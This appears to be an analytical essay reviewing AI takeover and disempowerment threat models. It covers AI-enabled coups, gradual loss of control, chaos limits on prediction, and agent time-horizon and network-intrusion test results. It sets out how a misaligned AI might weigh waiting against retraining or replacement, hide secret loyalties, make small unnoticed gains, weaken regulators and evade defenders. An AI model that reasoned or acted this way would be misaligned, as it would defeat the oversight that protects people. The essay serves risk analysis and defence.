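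An AI that tries to take over also faces a first critical try. Yudkowsky makes nearly the same point about people who might use an AI to shut down every rival project by force. He writes that they would not get a thousand failed tries "because people will notice". Similarly, an AI acting against people might simulate parts of its plan, but it could not rehearse on the real governments and armies whose response would matter, just as no state can rehearse a nuclear first strike on its actual target. Bostrom's AI overcomes this problem by becoming so strong that surprises hardly matter.

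People, however, have to survive every attempt, and different AIs might make many. If twenty AIs each tried once, with an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 64%. If people learned enough from each failure to halve the next attempt's chance of success, the chance of at least one success would stay below 10% no matter how many AIs tried. The overall risk therefore depends heavily on how well people learn from failed attempts.

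### Could an AI afford to wait?

Under the waiting rule described earlier, an AI should wait while its chance of success is growing faster than its risk of losing the opportunity. Bostrom and Karnofsky both expect a capable AI to be patient, since it would gain more copies, resources and trust over time.

An AI that waits may be replaced in ways that a human plotter would not be. Its developers may retrain it and change its goals, retire it in favour of a newer model, or build a rival that takes over first. Suppose an AI would have a 5% chance of success now and a 60% chance in two years. If developers have an 80% chance of altering or replacing it each year, it has only a 4% chance of lasting two years, so waiting gives it a 2.4% chance of success overall and it would do better to act at once. If the annual risk is 30%, waiting gives it about a 29% chance and is the better choice.

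Developers often replace their leading models within a year, so a high annual risk is quite plausible. On this view, people should expect early attempts by AIs too weak to succeed, which would give people warning and a chance to improve their defences.

An AI could avoid much of the pressure to act early if its goals survived its replacement. The AI in *AI 2027* does this by designing its own successor. Sable faces the same problem and delays improving itself until it can do so without changing what it wants. An AI might expect the next model to have similar goals anyway. A system capable enough to have a realistic chance of success would probably also be good at judging its odds, so the reckless attempts would come mostly from weaker systems. But an AI might be superhuman at some tasks and still reason badly about its own future, particularly if its training never tested that.

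Early failures would help only if people acted on them. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that they would be enough, because people in civil wars and revolutions can go from not fighting to fighting very quickly once they see an opportunity. The race ending of *AI 2027* more pessimistically assumes that people could find strong evidence and carry on because a competitor was close behind.

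Another objection is that an AI with poor odds has better options than attempting a takeover. It could trade with people, try to persuade them to share its aims, or seek legal rights. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 1, a failed attempt at 0 and the best peaceful outcome at v. It should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is greater than v. If trade would get it 30% of what it wants, it needs better than a 30% chance. An AI with modest goals might get 95% of what it wanted peacefully, in which case even a 90% chance of takeover would not be worth the risk. An AI that wanted as many resources as possible would have much less reason to compromise.

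Bargains between people and AIs would have to overcome the commitment problem that Fearon identified between rising and declining states. People could promise an AI certain rights and then retrain it, and an AI could promise to respect people's property and then break that promise once it was stronger. Karnofsky would not count on compromise from AIs that were able to defeat humanity entirely. Trade therefore seems most useful while a takeover attempt would still carry a serious risk of failure, and people would need to create reliable ways to ensure that both sides keep their promises before that period ended.

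### Coups that need fewer people

A group of people could also use AI to seize power, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists as a separate danger from AI takeover. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone seizing power has always needed many others to cooperate, and that advanced AI could do the work of those people.

They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AIs that are openly loyal to him. Someone at an AI company could secretly build loyalty to himself into systems that governments later rely on. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or cyberattacks. A plot could combine all three.

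AI would replace the people whose choices often decide whether a coup succeeds, such as General Fromm and Major Remer in July 1944. In the earlier example, plotters who needed ten army units, each with an independent 70% chance of cooperating, had less than a 3% chance of success. If one AI system runs all ten units and the plotters have a 70% chance of controlling it, their chance of success is 70%. Far fewer people would also have to keep the secret.

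In exchange, the plotters would take on new risks, since auditors might discover the hidden loyalty or the AI might refuse to take part. If the plan had only a 50% chance of avoiding both problems, the overall chance of success would fall to 35%, still more than ten times the original figure. The calculation assumes that AI already runs the forces that matter. If it controls only a few drones and some office work, the plotters would still need soldiers.

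If AI made good opportunities for a coup more common, there would be more attempts, and fewer plots would collapse before they began. The success rate per attempt might change less, since plotters already tend to wait for a good opportunity. AI could also help the winners stay in power by replacing officials and police who might refuse to work for them, which might make it easier to go from seizing a capital to governing a country.

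Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers train AIs to refuse to help with coups, that independent experts check the systems for secret loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the most powerful ones. These measures would make a coup depend on more people again. If an army bought its AI from several unrelated developers, for example, plotters would have to gain control of several systems instead of one.

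### Doubts about a small lead

Some writers expect the first country or company to build advanced AI to gain a decisive advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine. It depends on three steps. First, AI automates AI research, so that even a small lead keeps growing. The leader then uses its AI to develop new weapons. Finally, it disarms its rivals, or threatens to, with little loss to itself.

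The first step depends heavily on the speed of progress. If an AI project's research capability doubles every six months, a six-month lead makes the leader twice as capable as its closest rival. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader 64 times as capable. This is why the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, thinks that a lead of only months could be decisive.

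In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that an ordinary lead would be enough for one AI to dominate another. They imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. It may take an AI at level 30 to dominate one at level 15, whereas proponents of racing seem to assume that an AI at some level could dominate an AI one level behind it. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, and robots and factories may improve more slowly than software.

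Rivals can also close the gap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. A rival could therefore steal the leading model. It might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres if it expected to be dominated otherwise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not consider this conclusive, since better AI might also improve security, and very rapid self-improvement could still open a large gap.

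These doubts are strongest when the attacker is a state or a company. Stealing an AI would help a rival state catch up, but if the AI has dangerous goals, the stolen copy would probably share them and could become the original's ally inside the rival's systems. Close competition between developers also makes a unilateral advantage less likely, but it doesn't rule out a coordination advantage, because the developers' AIs might find that they have more to gain from working with each other than with their owners.

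Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that an intelligence explosion might not give its leader a decisive advantage, because such rapid progress would make the leader more likely to lose control of its own AI. This is a good reason for governments not to race, but it is much less reassuring about AI takeover, because an AI that escaped the leader's control might hold the advantage the leader had hoped to gain.

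## AI scenarios that depend on accumulation

People could also lose control to AI without any final strike. An AI might follow a cumulative strategy, gathering power in small steps. Or companies, governments and ordinary users might each hand AI a little more control for their own reasons, until people as a whole have little influence left. Nobody plans this second outcome, so it isn't a strategy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and attributes it to many agents.

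Both scenarios depend on an accumulated total, so averages, thresholds and repair matter in each. Exposure might stop an AI's plan, but a drift happens in the open, with no plan to expose.

### Power that people hand over

Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, complains that most discussion focuses on one scenario, in which a superintelligent AI escapes and takes over the world. An AI could do enormous harm with much less than a decisive strategic advantage. He defines a "major strategic advantage" as enough superiority to pose a catastrophic risk to society, meaning ten million or more deaths. An AI might gain this advantage through great skill in a single field, such as manipulation or cyberwarfare.

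An AI also would not necessarily have to escape, because its owners might free it. They might do so because rivals with freer AIs earn more, because they trust it, or because they think it wrong to confine it. It might also stay officially confined while controlling decisions in practice. Sotala imagines an AI that officially only advises a company, but its advice has never been wrong, so no employee will risk their job by going against it. In one of his scenarios, Google follows such an adviser into increasingly questionable decisions that add to its power. Code written by the AI secretly sabotages other AI projects until Google dominates the world.

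Most of that adviser's gains are cumulative. Each recommendation is profitable by itself, and the AI loses little if a manager rejects one. The sabotage risks discovery, but an AI that gave only good advice would have little to hide except its aims, which is an advantage over secretly preparing a strike. However, the AI must keep serving its owners well until it no longer needs their approval.

Sotala's "gradual takeover" scenario begins without any plan. Companies, governments and individuals hand functions to simple AI systems, and upgrades make some of these systems generally intelligent. Eventually the systems make all the decisions. People know this is risky, but by then they have built much of society around the systems and benefit from them. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, adds that an AI that gained power gradually might later find a way to become much more powerful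 all at once. Gradual delegation could therefore openly give an AI the money, computers and authority that Sable had to gather in secret.

Loss of control of this kind may never look like a contest between humanity and AI. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that if people delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, they would have no other way of getting it done, and the AIs could stop anyone who tried to replace them. Nearly everyone "doing anything in the world" would by then be an AI, and most of them would not want the change reversed.

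### Christiano's whimper and bang

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) gives the fuller version of this account. It starts from the difference between goals people can measure quickly and goals they actually care about. A campaign can test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but no quick experiment shows whether electing her would help create the society Bob wants. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap. Police forces, for example, might keep getting better at reducing complaints, first by preventing crime and eventually by hiding their failures.

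For a while, people notice such problems and choose better measures. Later, society becomes too complex for unaided human reasoning, so AI has to make the corrections too, and people judge them by something else that is easy to measure. Christiano, who calls this scenario "going out with a whimper", expects popular movements for reform but thinks they will be poorly directed. Some states may slow down, and he expects them to fall behind economically and militarily. People may never agree that things have gone wrong, partly because many of them really will be getting richer.

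The other half of Christiano's account concerns AI systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that sought influence would perform well because people give more responsibility to systems that do. Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce such systems. They would not need to plan together. Each would behave well as long as that helped it gain influence, apart from occasional failures, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears. If people dealt promptly with every small failure, they might never see a medium-sized one that alarmed them enough to act.

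This half, which Christiano calls "going out with a bang", ends suddenly. Society comes to depend so much on automated systems that it could not recover if many failed together. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack makes a few of them fail, and their failures disrupt others. Influence-seeking systems now have less reason to behave well, since they gain more from a strong position after the collapse than from the approval of institutions that are breaking down. The build-up is gradual, but the failures are correlated. Years of good behaviour by a thousand systems would be weak evidence of safety if they all behaved well for the same temporary reason.

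Ordinary software has already failed in a correlated way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. Most organisations recovered within days because technicians could repair the machines by hand and the software did nothing to keep control. Christiano's ending requires that people can no longer make such repairs and that the software acts to keep control.

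He also describes a quieter ending, in which military leaders issue an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. The leaders' emergency response then fails for the same reason. A comment under *What failure looks like* warns that such descriptions can mislead readers into thinking force plays no part, when the AIs would by then control every army that mattered. The correction is fair, because the absence of fighting would show only that people had no chance of winning.

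### Crises that weaken society

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a "decisive" hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or permanent decline. She also describes an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until "a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

Kasirzadeh compares the decisive and accumulative cases through systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a system affect one another. A disturbance in one part spreads to the parts connected to it, and may grow as each failure overloads the next part. Past some threshold, the whole system changes abruptly. She concentrates on the economic, political and military parts of the world. In the decisive case, one superintelligence reaches all of these parts and nothing holds it back. In the accumulative case, many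 AI systems each disturb a few parts, and these disturbances combine until society can no longer correct itself.

Her example is a story set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the story, fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use household devices to attack power and communication networks. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth.

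An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI trading had already made unstable. People riot because they no longer trust their governments or each other. Governments are busy with their own emergencies and cannot organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The long build-up could matter more than the trigger. Suppose a healthy society has a 0.2% chance each year of a shock big enough to destroy it, while a fragile one has a 5% chance because smaller shocks would suffice. Over twenty years, the chance of collapse is about 4% for the healthy society and 64% for the fragile one. Many different shocks could destroy the fragile society, so nobody needs to predict which will come first.

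Kasirzadeh hypothesizes that even a modest disturbance could bring down a weakened society, but her story illustrates this less well than it could. Simultaneous blackouts across three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too, so it is hard to tell how much of the collapse comes from the years of erosion.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. These connections explain how a crisis spreads, but not why nobody could recover from it. World output fell by about 3% in 2020 and passed its previous level the next year, helped by vaccines that spread through the same connections. Kasirzadeh leaves locating the threshold to other work and calls for simulations and monitoring to find warning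 signs. The claim that a collapse would be permanent is therefore the least supported part of her account.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a path that needs neither a crisis nor an AI that seeks power. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well largely because these institutions depended on people to function. If AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for people in almost every role, the institutions can keep growing while serving people less and less.

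People have economic influence because companies need their labour and want their spending. A company that replaces its workers with AI saves money, but if most companies do so, wages fall and people account for less of total spending. Companies then earn more by supplying other companies, governments and AI systems, so the economy produces more of what those buyers want.

States depend on citizens to pay taxes, fight, and staff government offices, which is why strikes, protests and mutinies work. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and used automated police would have much less reason to listen to its citizens. Rulers with large oil revenues are a partial precedent, since many provide for their citizens without giving them much say. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one, so institutions that are already strong may survive a change in where the government's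 money comes from.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, told 80,000 Hours that citizens living on a state income might become something like full-time activists, because they could get ahead only by pressing for a larger payment. They might also have to compete with simulated beings for resources. The resources that support one person could perhaps run a great many such beings who seemed more sympathetic, and some people might come to think it irresponsible to spend those resources on humans.

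The cultural mechanism is less obvious. Until now, people have had to create and pass on every idea, so a belief system that ruined its followers tended to run out of people to spread it. AI could produce ideas, art and companionship without relying on people, so beliefs that harm people could spread as long as they kept attracting attention or suited the organisations promoting them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these losses would reinforce one another. Voters might try to protect human jobs by law, but companies enriched by AI could spend some of their profits on lobbying and changing public opinion. Weaker laws would let these companies replace more people, which would leave voters with even less money and influence. People might therefore notice the problem and still be unable to stop it.

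Competition would add to the pressure, because companies and countries that kept people in charge might lose to those that did not. How quickly they lost would depend on how much growth they gave up. If a country grows two percentage points a year more slowly than its rivals, its economy halves relative to theirs in about 35 years. If AI widened the gap to 20 points, that would take about three and a half years. A country could tolerate the smaller gap for decades, but the larger one would soon endanger its security.

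People could lose influence and still become richer. If the economy grew twentyfold while their share of it fell from 100% to 10%, they would have twice as much as before. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people would keep losing influence. People need a lot of land, energy and food, and if they had no influence left, they could not stop others from putting those resources to more profitable uses. In the extreme case, humanity could die out without anyone intending it.

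### Objections from Davidson and Jedlička

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, finds gradual disempowerment much less convincing than a power grab by AI or by people. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he grants that people may stop earning wages but argues that they would still own companies, shares and land. If AIs could not own property, all the income from their labour would go to human owners. If AIs did earn wages, governments could tax them heavily. With most of the money, people would also still decide which cultural products succeed. He expects wealth and power to become very concentrated, but he doesn't see how the heads of the leading states and AI companies would lose their power. There are few enough of them to coordinate, and they could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading.

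Davidson also thinks people can respond to these problems as they emerge. A coup or an AI takeover might leave no time to respond, whereas a gradual process gives people years to study it and powerful AI to help them. Those AIs could also work on alignment, so systems that are only slightly misaligned might be corrected. He guesses that humans losing all power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

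That figure applies to a narrow case. It excludes most of Christiano's account, because Christiano assumes that alignment fails. It also excludes a world in which a few hundred owners control everything, because Davidson counts that as concentration of power, even though nearly everyone else would have lost their influence just as Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Kulveit has replied that much depends on what "alignment" means. If it means that an AI does roughly what its developer wants and approves of, he thinks everyone could still lose power, because companies, states and other organisations will deploy most AIs, and these organisations' aims match people's interests less closely than they appear to. He also doubts that owning shares would protect people as well as Davidson supposes. This reply is strong for ordinary shareholders, who already know little about what their companies do,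 but weaker for a president or chief executive who directly controls an obedient AI.

Davidson himself tried to make the strongest case for the argument and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his version, about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete, and slightly misaligned AIs sell better than truthful ones. People who profit from these AIs adopt beliefs that justify using them. Those who see the danger deploy less AI, so they control less of the economy each year.

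The Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that the people in these stories are too passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group include only feedback that reinforces the danger. People threatened by new technology have organised in the past. The Luddites broke textile machinery in England in 1811–12, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Workers threatened by AI are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. People also tend to resist when they feel someone is taking away their freedom, a response psychologists call reactance.

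Jedlička expects regions to adopt AI at different speeds. The European Union has stronger labour protections than the United States, for example, and China's government has tighter control over companies. He also introduces the "social singularity", in which people's expectations of advanced AI cause a sudden social upheaval before the technology arrives. If enough people believe a prediction of disempowerment, they may act to make it false.

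These writers consider resistance but claim it would fail, so the charge that they leave it out is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and mentions feedback that contains a crisis, but doesn't say when it would stop working. Kulveit and colleagues ask directly whether people would notice and coordinate, and Christiano expects both reform movements and states that slow down. Jedlička is right, though, that none of them examines closely how political movements form, win or lose.

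His historical examples don't show that resistance would succeed either. He acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. He also accepts that present protests are too small to stop the spread of AI, that a suppressed revolt might strengthen those in power, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any upheaval. His argument gives reason to think a smooth, gradual loss of control is less likely, but it does not settle whether people would keep control after an upheaval.

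### Drift, threshold and counter-pressure

A simple model helps to show where these writers disagree. Let x be the share of influence over society that AI holds, and suppose two percentage points pass from people to AI each year. People win some back. The more AI holds, the more there is to win back, but the less influence people have left to do it with. Suppose they recover

0.125 × x × (1 − x)

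a year. AI's share then settles at 20%, where recovery exactly matches the drift. If a crisis pushed it to 70%, people would gradually return it to 20%. If a crisis pushed it to 85%, they would recover less than two points a year and eventually lose the rest. The threshold is at 80%, and nothing dramatic need happen when society crosses it.

Recovery never exceeds about 3.1 points a year, so drift faster than that would remove the stable point. At four points a year, AI's share would go from nothing to everything in about 65 years. A crisis that halved people's ability to recover influence would also remove the stable point, even at the original drift of two points. Kasirzadeh fears something similar from lost trust and weakened institutions. Jedlička describes the stage at which resistance grows with AI's role, and Kulveit and colleagues describe the stage at which it shrinks. Both could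 be right, in which case the outcome depends on whether people act early enough.

Nobody knows the real numbers, and influence has no agreed unit. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking indirect signs, such as the share of major business decisions that AI makes and the share of popular culture that it produces. Anthropic's data on how people use its Claude models give a small example. In August 2025, users fully delegated a task in about 49% of conversations, more often than they worked through one with the model. By November the figure had fallen back to about 45%, so delegation can decrease, at least over a few months. These figures also measure only use, and someone who delegates a task but can still do it without AI has lost little control.

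Counter-pressure is easier to observe, but its strength is hard to measure. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37% in 2021. Such concern affects the drift only if it changes what companies and governments do, as it sometimes has. After a strike of nearly five months in 2023, Hollywood's writers won a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use AI. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a measure that would have discouraged states from regulating AI. Jedlička also lists hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage AI models by corrupting their training data, though neither has had much visible effect.

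An AI deliberately accumulating power would try to influence both sides of this balance. It could keep each gain too small to provoke a response, like Schelling's child wading into the water, and use some of its influence to weaken unions, regulators or rival AIs. Unplanned drift is not directed this way, so it may continue where it provokes the strongest resistance. Evidence that people can slow ordinary automation is therefore only partly reassuring about an AI that knows what they are likely to resist.

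The best available test of the threshold is whether people could still take a task back. A hospital, bank or ministry could find out by running for a day without its AI systems, much as organisations rehearse for a power cut. This would show whether enough staff still knew how to do the work, and whether supposedly separate systems relied on the same AI model. Christiano warns that reducing such dependence on a large scale might be very expensive. It would probably cost less while many of the people who used to do the work are still employed.

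## How unpredictability changes the plausibility of each kind of AI scenario

A plan may depend on one official hesitating at one moment, and greater intelligence may not make that hesitation easier to predict. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, generalize this into an argument about what a very capable AI could do. The argument is strongest against plans that need many such predictions in a row, and few published takeover scenarios involve such plans.

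### The argument from chaos

Heninger and Johnson imagine a mind with unlimited thinking power and memory that still has to obey the laws of physics. It cannot measure anything perfectly, so small errors grow and limit its forecasts of chaotic systems, just as they limit a pinball player's. Weather simulations that look more than about ten days ahead are less accurate than a guess based on the location's past climate.

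People can be close to the best possible performance at a task because it is so easy that nearly everyone masters it, like tic-tac-toe, or because it is so hard that no intelligence could do it well, like planning a pinball's path several bounces ahead. Chess is neither, and computers have beaten the best human players since 1997. A takeover would draw on many skills, so its plausibility depends partly on how many of them resemble chess rather than pinball.

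Chaos may limit how well an AI could predict a particular person's response to manipulation. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically in some conditions, and according to AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), this typically makes their detailed activity unpredictable within about a second. If such chaos affects behaviour, an AI could not simulate someone's brain and try out sentences on the simulation until one worked. It would have to rely on general knowledge of how people behave, as human persuaders do. AI Impacts suggested checking this against the most effective brainwashing people have achieved, but had not done so. Heninger and Johnson also leave open whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic.

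Unpredictability most clearly undermines a story in which an AI confined to a computer makes a remark to its operator. The remark slightly changes the operator's tone of voice with the next person, starting a long series of reactions, all foreseen by the AI, that ends with factories that can kill everyone. AI Impacts calls this ridiculous because no intelligence could make all those predictions. But it concedes that the argument "is not a crux for many people", meaning that few people's views on AI risk depend on it. AI Impacts knew the story only from conversation and had not found it in print.

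Chaos can also make averages unpredictable. Some systems settle into one of several patterns depending on how they start, and in others the averages themselves drift unpredictably. A coup is somewhat like the first type. In the earlier example of ten commanders, a small change in one man's willingness to join determined whether all ten rebelled or only one did, so even a good survey of the officers' average opinion would not have predicted the result. Karnofsky's scenario could be unpredictable in the same way if each AI waits to see how many others will join.

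### Planning around what nobody can predict

Critics reply that a capable planner would notice which steps are unpredictable and choose a plan without them. A burglar who cannot tell when a guard will look up can pick a building with no guard. AI Impacts expects something similar, because any intelligent planner has a reason to reduce the chaos around it.

This reply works well for Yudkowsky's hidden weapon, which would kill people however they reacted, although the AI would have to predict how the weapon would behave everywhere in the world. The reply is weaker when a plan needs people. Sable needs human workers for some time, but it mostly has to predict how many people will accept a job, which is easier than predicting whether a particular person will.

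Another reply is that people live in the same chaotic world and still carry out long projects, so chaos does not defeat every long plan. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks chaos rules out a takeover. But it does not make the story of the remark more plausible, because that story depends on foreseeing a long series of individual reactions, and human projects seldom do. Engineers, for example, test a part and change it if it fails.

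How much an AI could gain then depends on how much predictable structure people have not yet discovered. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence matters less for long-term goals than for short-term ones. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that people assisted by narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts doubts this, partly because politicians and executives may need charisma more than additional intelligence. It thinks chaos makes the advantage of intelligence smaller than one might expect, but not close to zero.

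A cumulative strategy can succeed with only a small advantage, as it did for the gambler who won 51% of his bets and staked one unit at a time. An AI that predicted people only slightly better than its rivals would gain little from that skill in a single stroke, but it might gain a great deal over thousands of small, separate dealings. Unpredictability is therefore a reason to expect a patient AI to accumulate small gains, provided that its dealings do not all share the same weakness.

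The third reply is that controlling a system can replace predicting it. A double pendulum swings chaotically, but vibrating its support rapidly enough can hold it upright. People can influence the weather slightly by seeding clouds, though AI Impacts notes that controlling it would take daily adjustments as new errors grew.

Controlling an unpredictable system requires continued contact with it and time to respond to what one sees. An AI that openly advises a government has both. An AI working in secret has less freedom to make corrections, since someone might notice each one. Human plotters in a coup have only hours to correct anything, but an AI could make thousands of decisions in that time. This speed would help most with steps that happen inside computers, because soldiers, lorries and factories would be no faster than before.

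| Scenario | What the AI would have to predict | How much chaos limits it |
|---|---|---|
| A remark that sets off a long series of reactions | Many particular people, one after another | Almost completely |
| Yudkowsky's hidden weapon | A new technology, with little need to predict people | Little, except where the technology itself is unpredictable |
| Sable and the race ending of *AI 2027* | How people respond on average, with time to correct errors | Moderately, and most at moments of crisis |
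| A coup using AI | Whether the remaining officers and officials join | A good deal, unless AI has replaced most of them |
| Gradual disempowerment | Nothing, since nobody is carrying out a plan | Hardly at all, though its course is hard to forecast |

### How far AI agents get along a chain

Tests of AI agents offer some direct evidence about long series of steps. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts this horizon at up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, on tasks with checkable answers.

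Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple explanation for why success falls as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. If its 50% horizon is T, it completes a task of length t with probability

0.5^(t/T)

This is the same formula as pⁿ, with n counting minutes of work instead of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. An agent that succeeds at 50% of 27-hour tasks would succeed at 80% of tasks that take about 9 hours and 99% of tasks that take about 23 minutes.

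The model fitted the early AI data fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI system in that data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, within the margin of error. The model did not fit the human data. Humans succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was more than 20%.

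Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after the researcher Gus Hamilton re-analysed METR's data. Hamilton let the failure rate change during a task by replacing the exponent t/T with (t/T)^k. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Every AI model had a k below 1, mostly around 0.6, while humans had about 0.37.

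| With a 50% horizon of 27 hours | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task with 99% success | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| Longest task with 80% success | 9 hours | 4 hours |
| Chance of completing a 270-hour task | 0.1% | 6% |

The newer model makes agents look less reliable on short tasks and much more capable on very long ones. For a takeover plan made of many short steps that must all work, the 99% horizon matters most, and it is very uncertain. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, partly because measuring it would take many more very short tasks.

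### What retries change

Ord's first model assumes that an agent fails the whole task if it fails any part. An agent that can check its work and repair mistakes violates this assumption, and it may become less likely to fail once it has dealt with the early difficulties. But the failure rate could also appear to drop because the tests mix easy and hard tasks. Agents tend to fail the hard ones early, so the tasks on which they last longest are mostly easy.

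METR has some evidence of such a mixture. GPT-5, an older model, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it has an even chance on each attempt at a mixed task, its overall success rate is 50%. Three attempts would raise that to 62.5%, compared with 87.5% if every task had an independent 50% chance on each attempt. No number of retries could raise it above 67%.

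Retries help an agent that has been unlucky, but not one that lacks the ability to do a task. The agent must also be able to tell whether an attempt has worked, and a failure must leave the situation much the same. METR's original tasks met these conditions unusually well, since a computer could score the answers, no other agents interfered and resources were plentiful. A human opponent who notices a failed attempt may make the next one harder.

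METR also distinguishes long tasks from large numbers of short ones. It counts solving a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many workers could split them. This is close to Wylie's distinction between sequential and cumulative strategies. An agent that fails half of its one-hour tasks would almost never get through a thousand that depended on one another, but it could complete about five hundred of a thousand separate ones. Time horizons are therefore a much better guide to how far an AI could get through a sequence than to how much it could accumulate.

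Test results may also overstate how reliably AI does ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-based estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the estimated task length was 33 times the length measured at OpenAI and 41 times the length measured at Google. Some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone, as Naam discusses, but even a much smaller gap would matter to a plan that depended on messy work with people.

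On METR's tasks, however, time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Another year at that rate would raise a 27-hour horizon to about 270 hours. Naam finds much slower growth in OpenAI's real work between June and October. Because both measures are growing, anyone who argues that AI cannot complete a long enough chain of steps should state the date to which the argument applies.

### A simulated network and its missing defenders

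In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published test results that show how reliable AI agents can be when nobody resists. The institute builds simulated company networks and asks models to break into them without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into its hardest network, Zero Energy, in every completed run, although the institute had not planted a route for them to find. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run was cut short by an unrelated fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time.

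A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in twelve out of twelve attempts about 5% of the time, so such a record does not prove perfect reliability. Even 78% would be a large improvement on earlier results. In a simpler simulation with 32 steps, The Decoder reports that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. If all 32 steps had to succeed and each had the same chance of success, a 30% overall success rate would imply about 96.3% per step, and 78% would require about 99.2%. Small improvements at each step, or better recovery from mistakes, can turn a plan that usually fails into one that usually works.

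The conditions of the Zero Energy test favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automatic security controls, but according to Thesis9, no security team was watching or responding. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, as if an intruder were already inside. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users. But it also had no internet access, which may have made the task harder.

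The absence of defenders matters most. AISI pointed out that its earlier simulations did not penalize models for actions that would have set off security alerts. Without such penalties, a failed attempt wastes only time and money, and the median cost of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run was about $168. Suppose a run takes 200 actions, each with a 1% chance of prompting an effective response on a guarded network. Only about 13% of runs would avoid such a response. The Zero Energy result is strong evidence that AI can find and complete a difficult series of steps, but it provides almost no evidence of whether AI could do so unnoticed.

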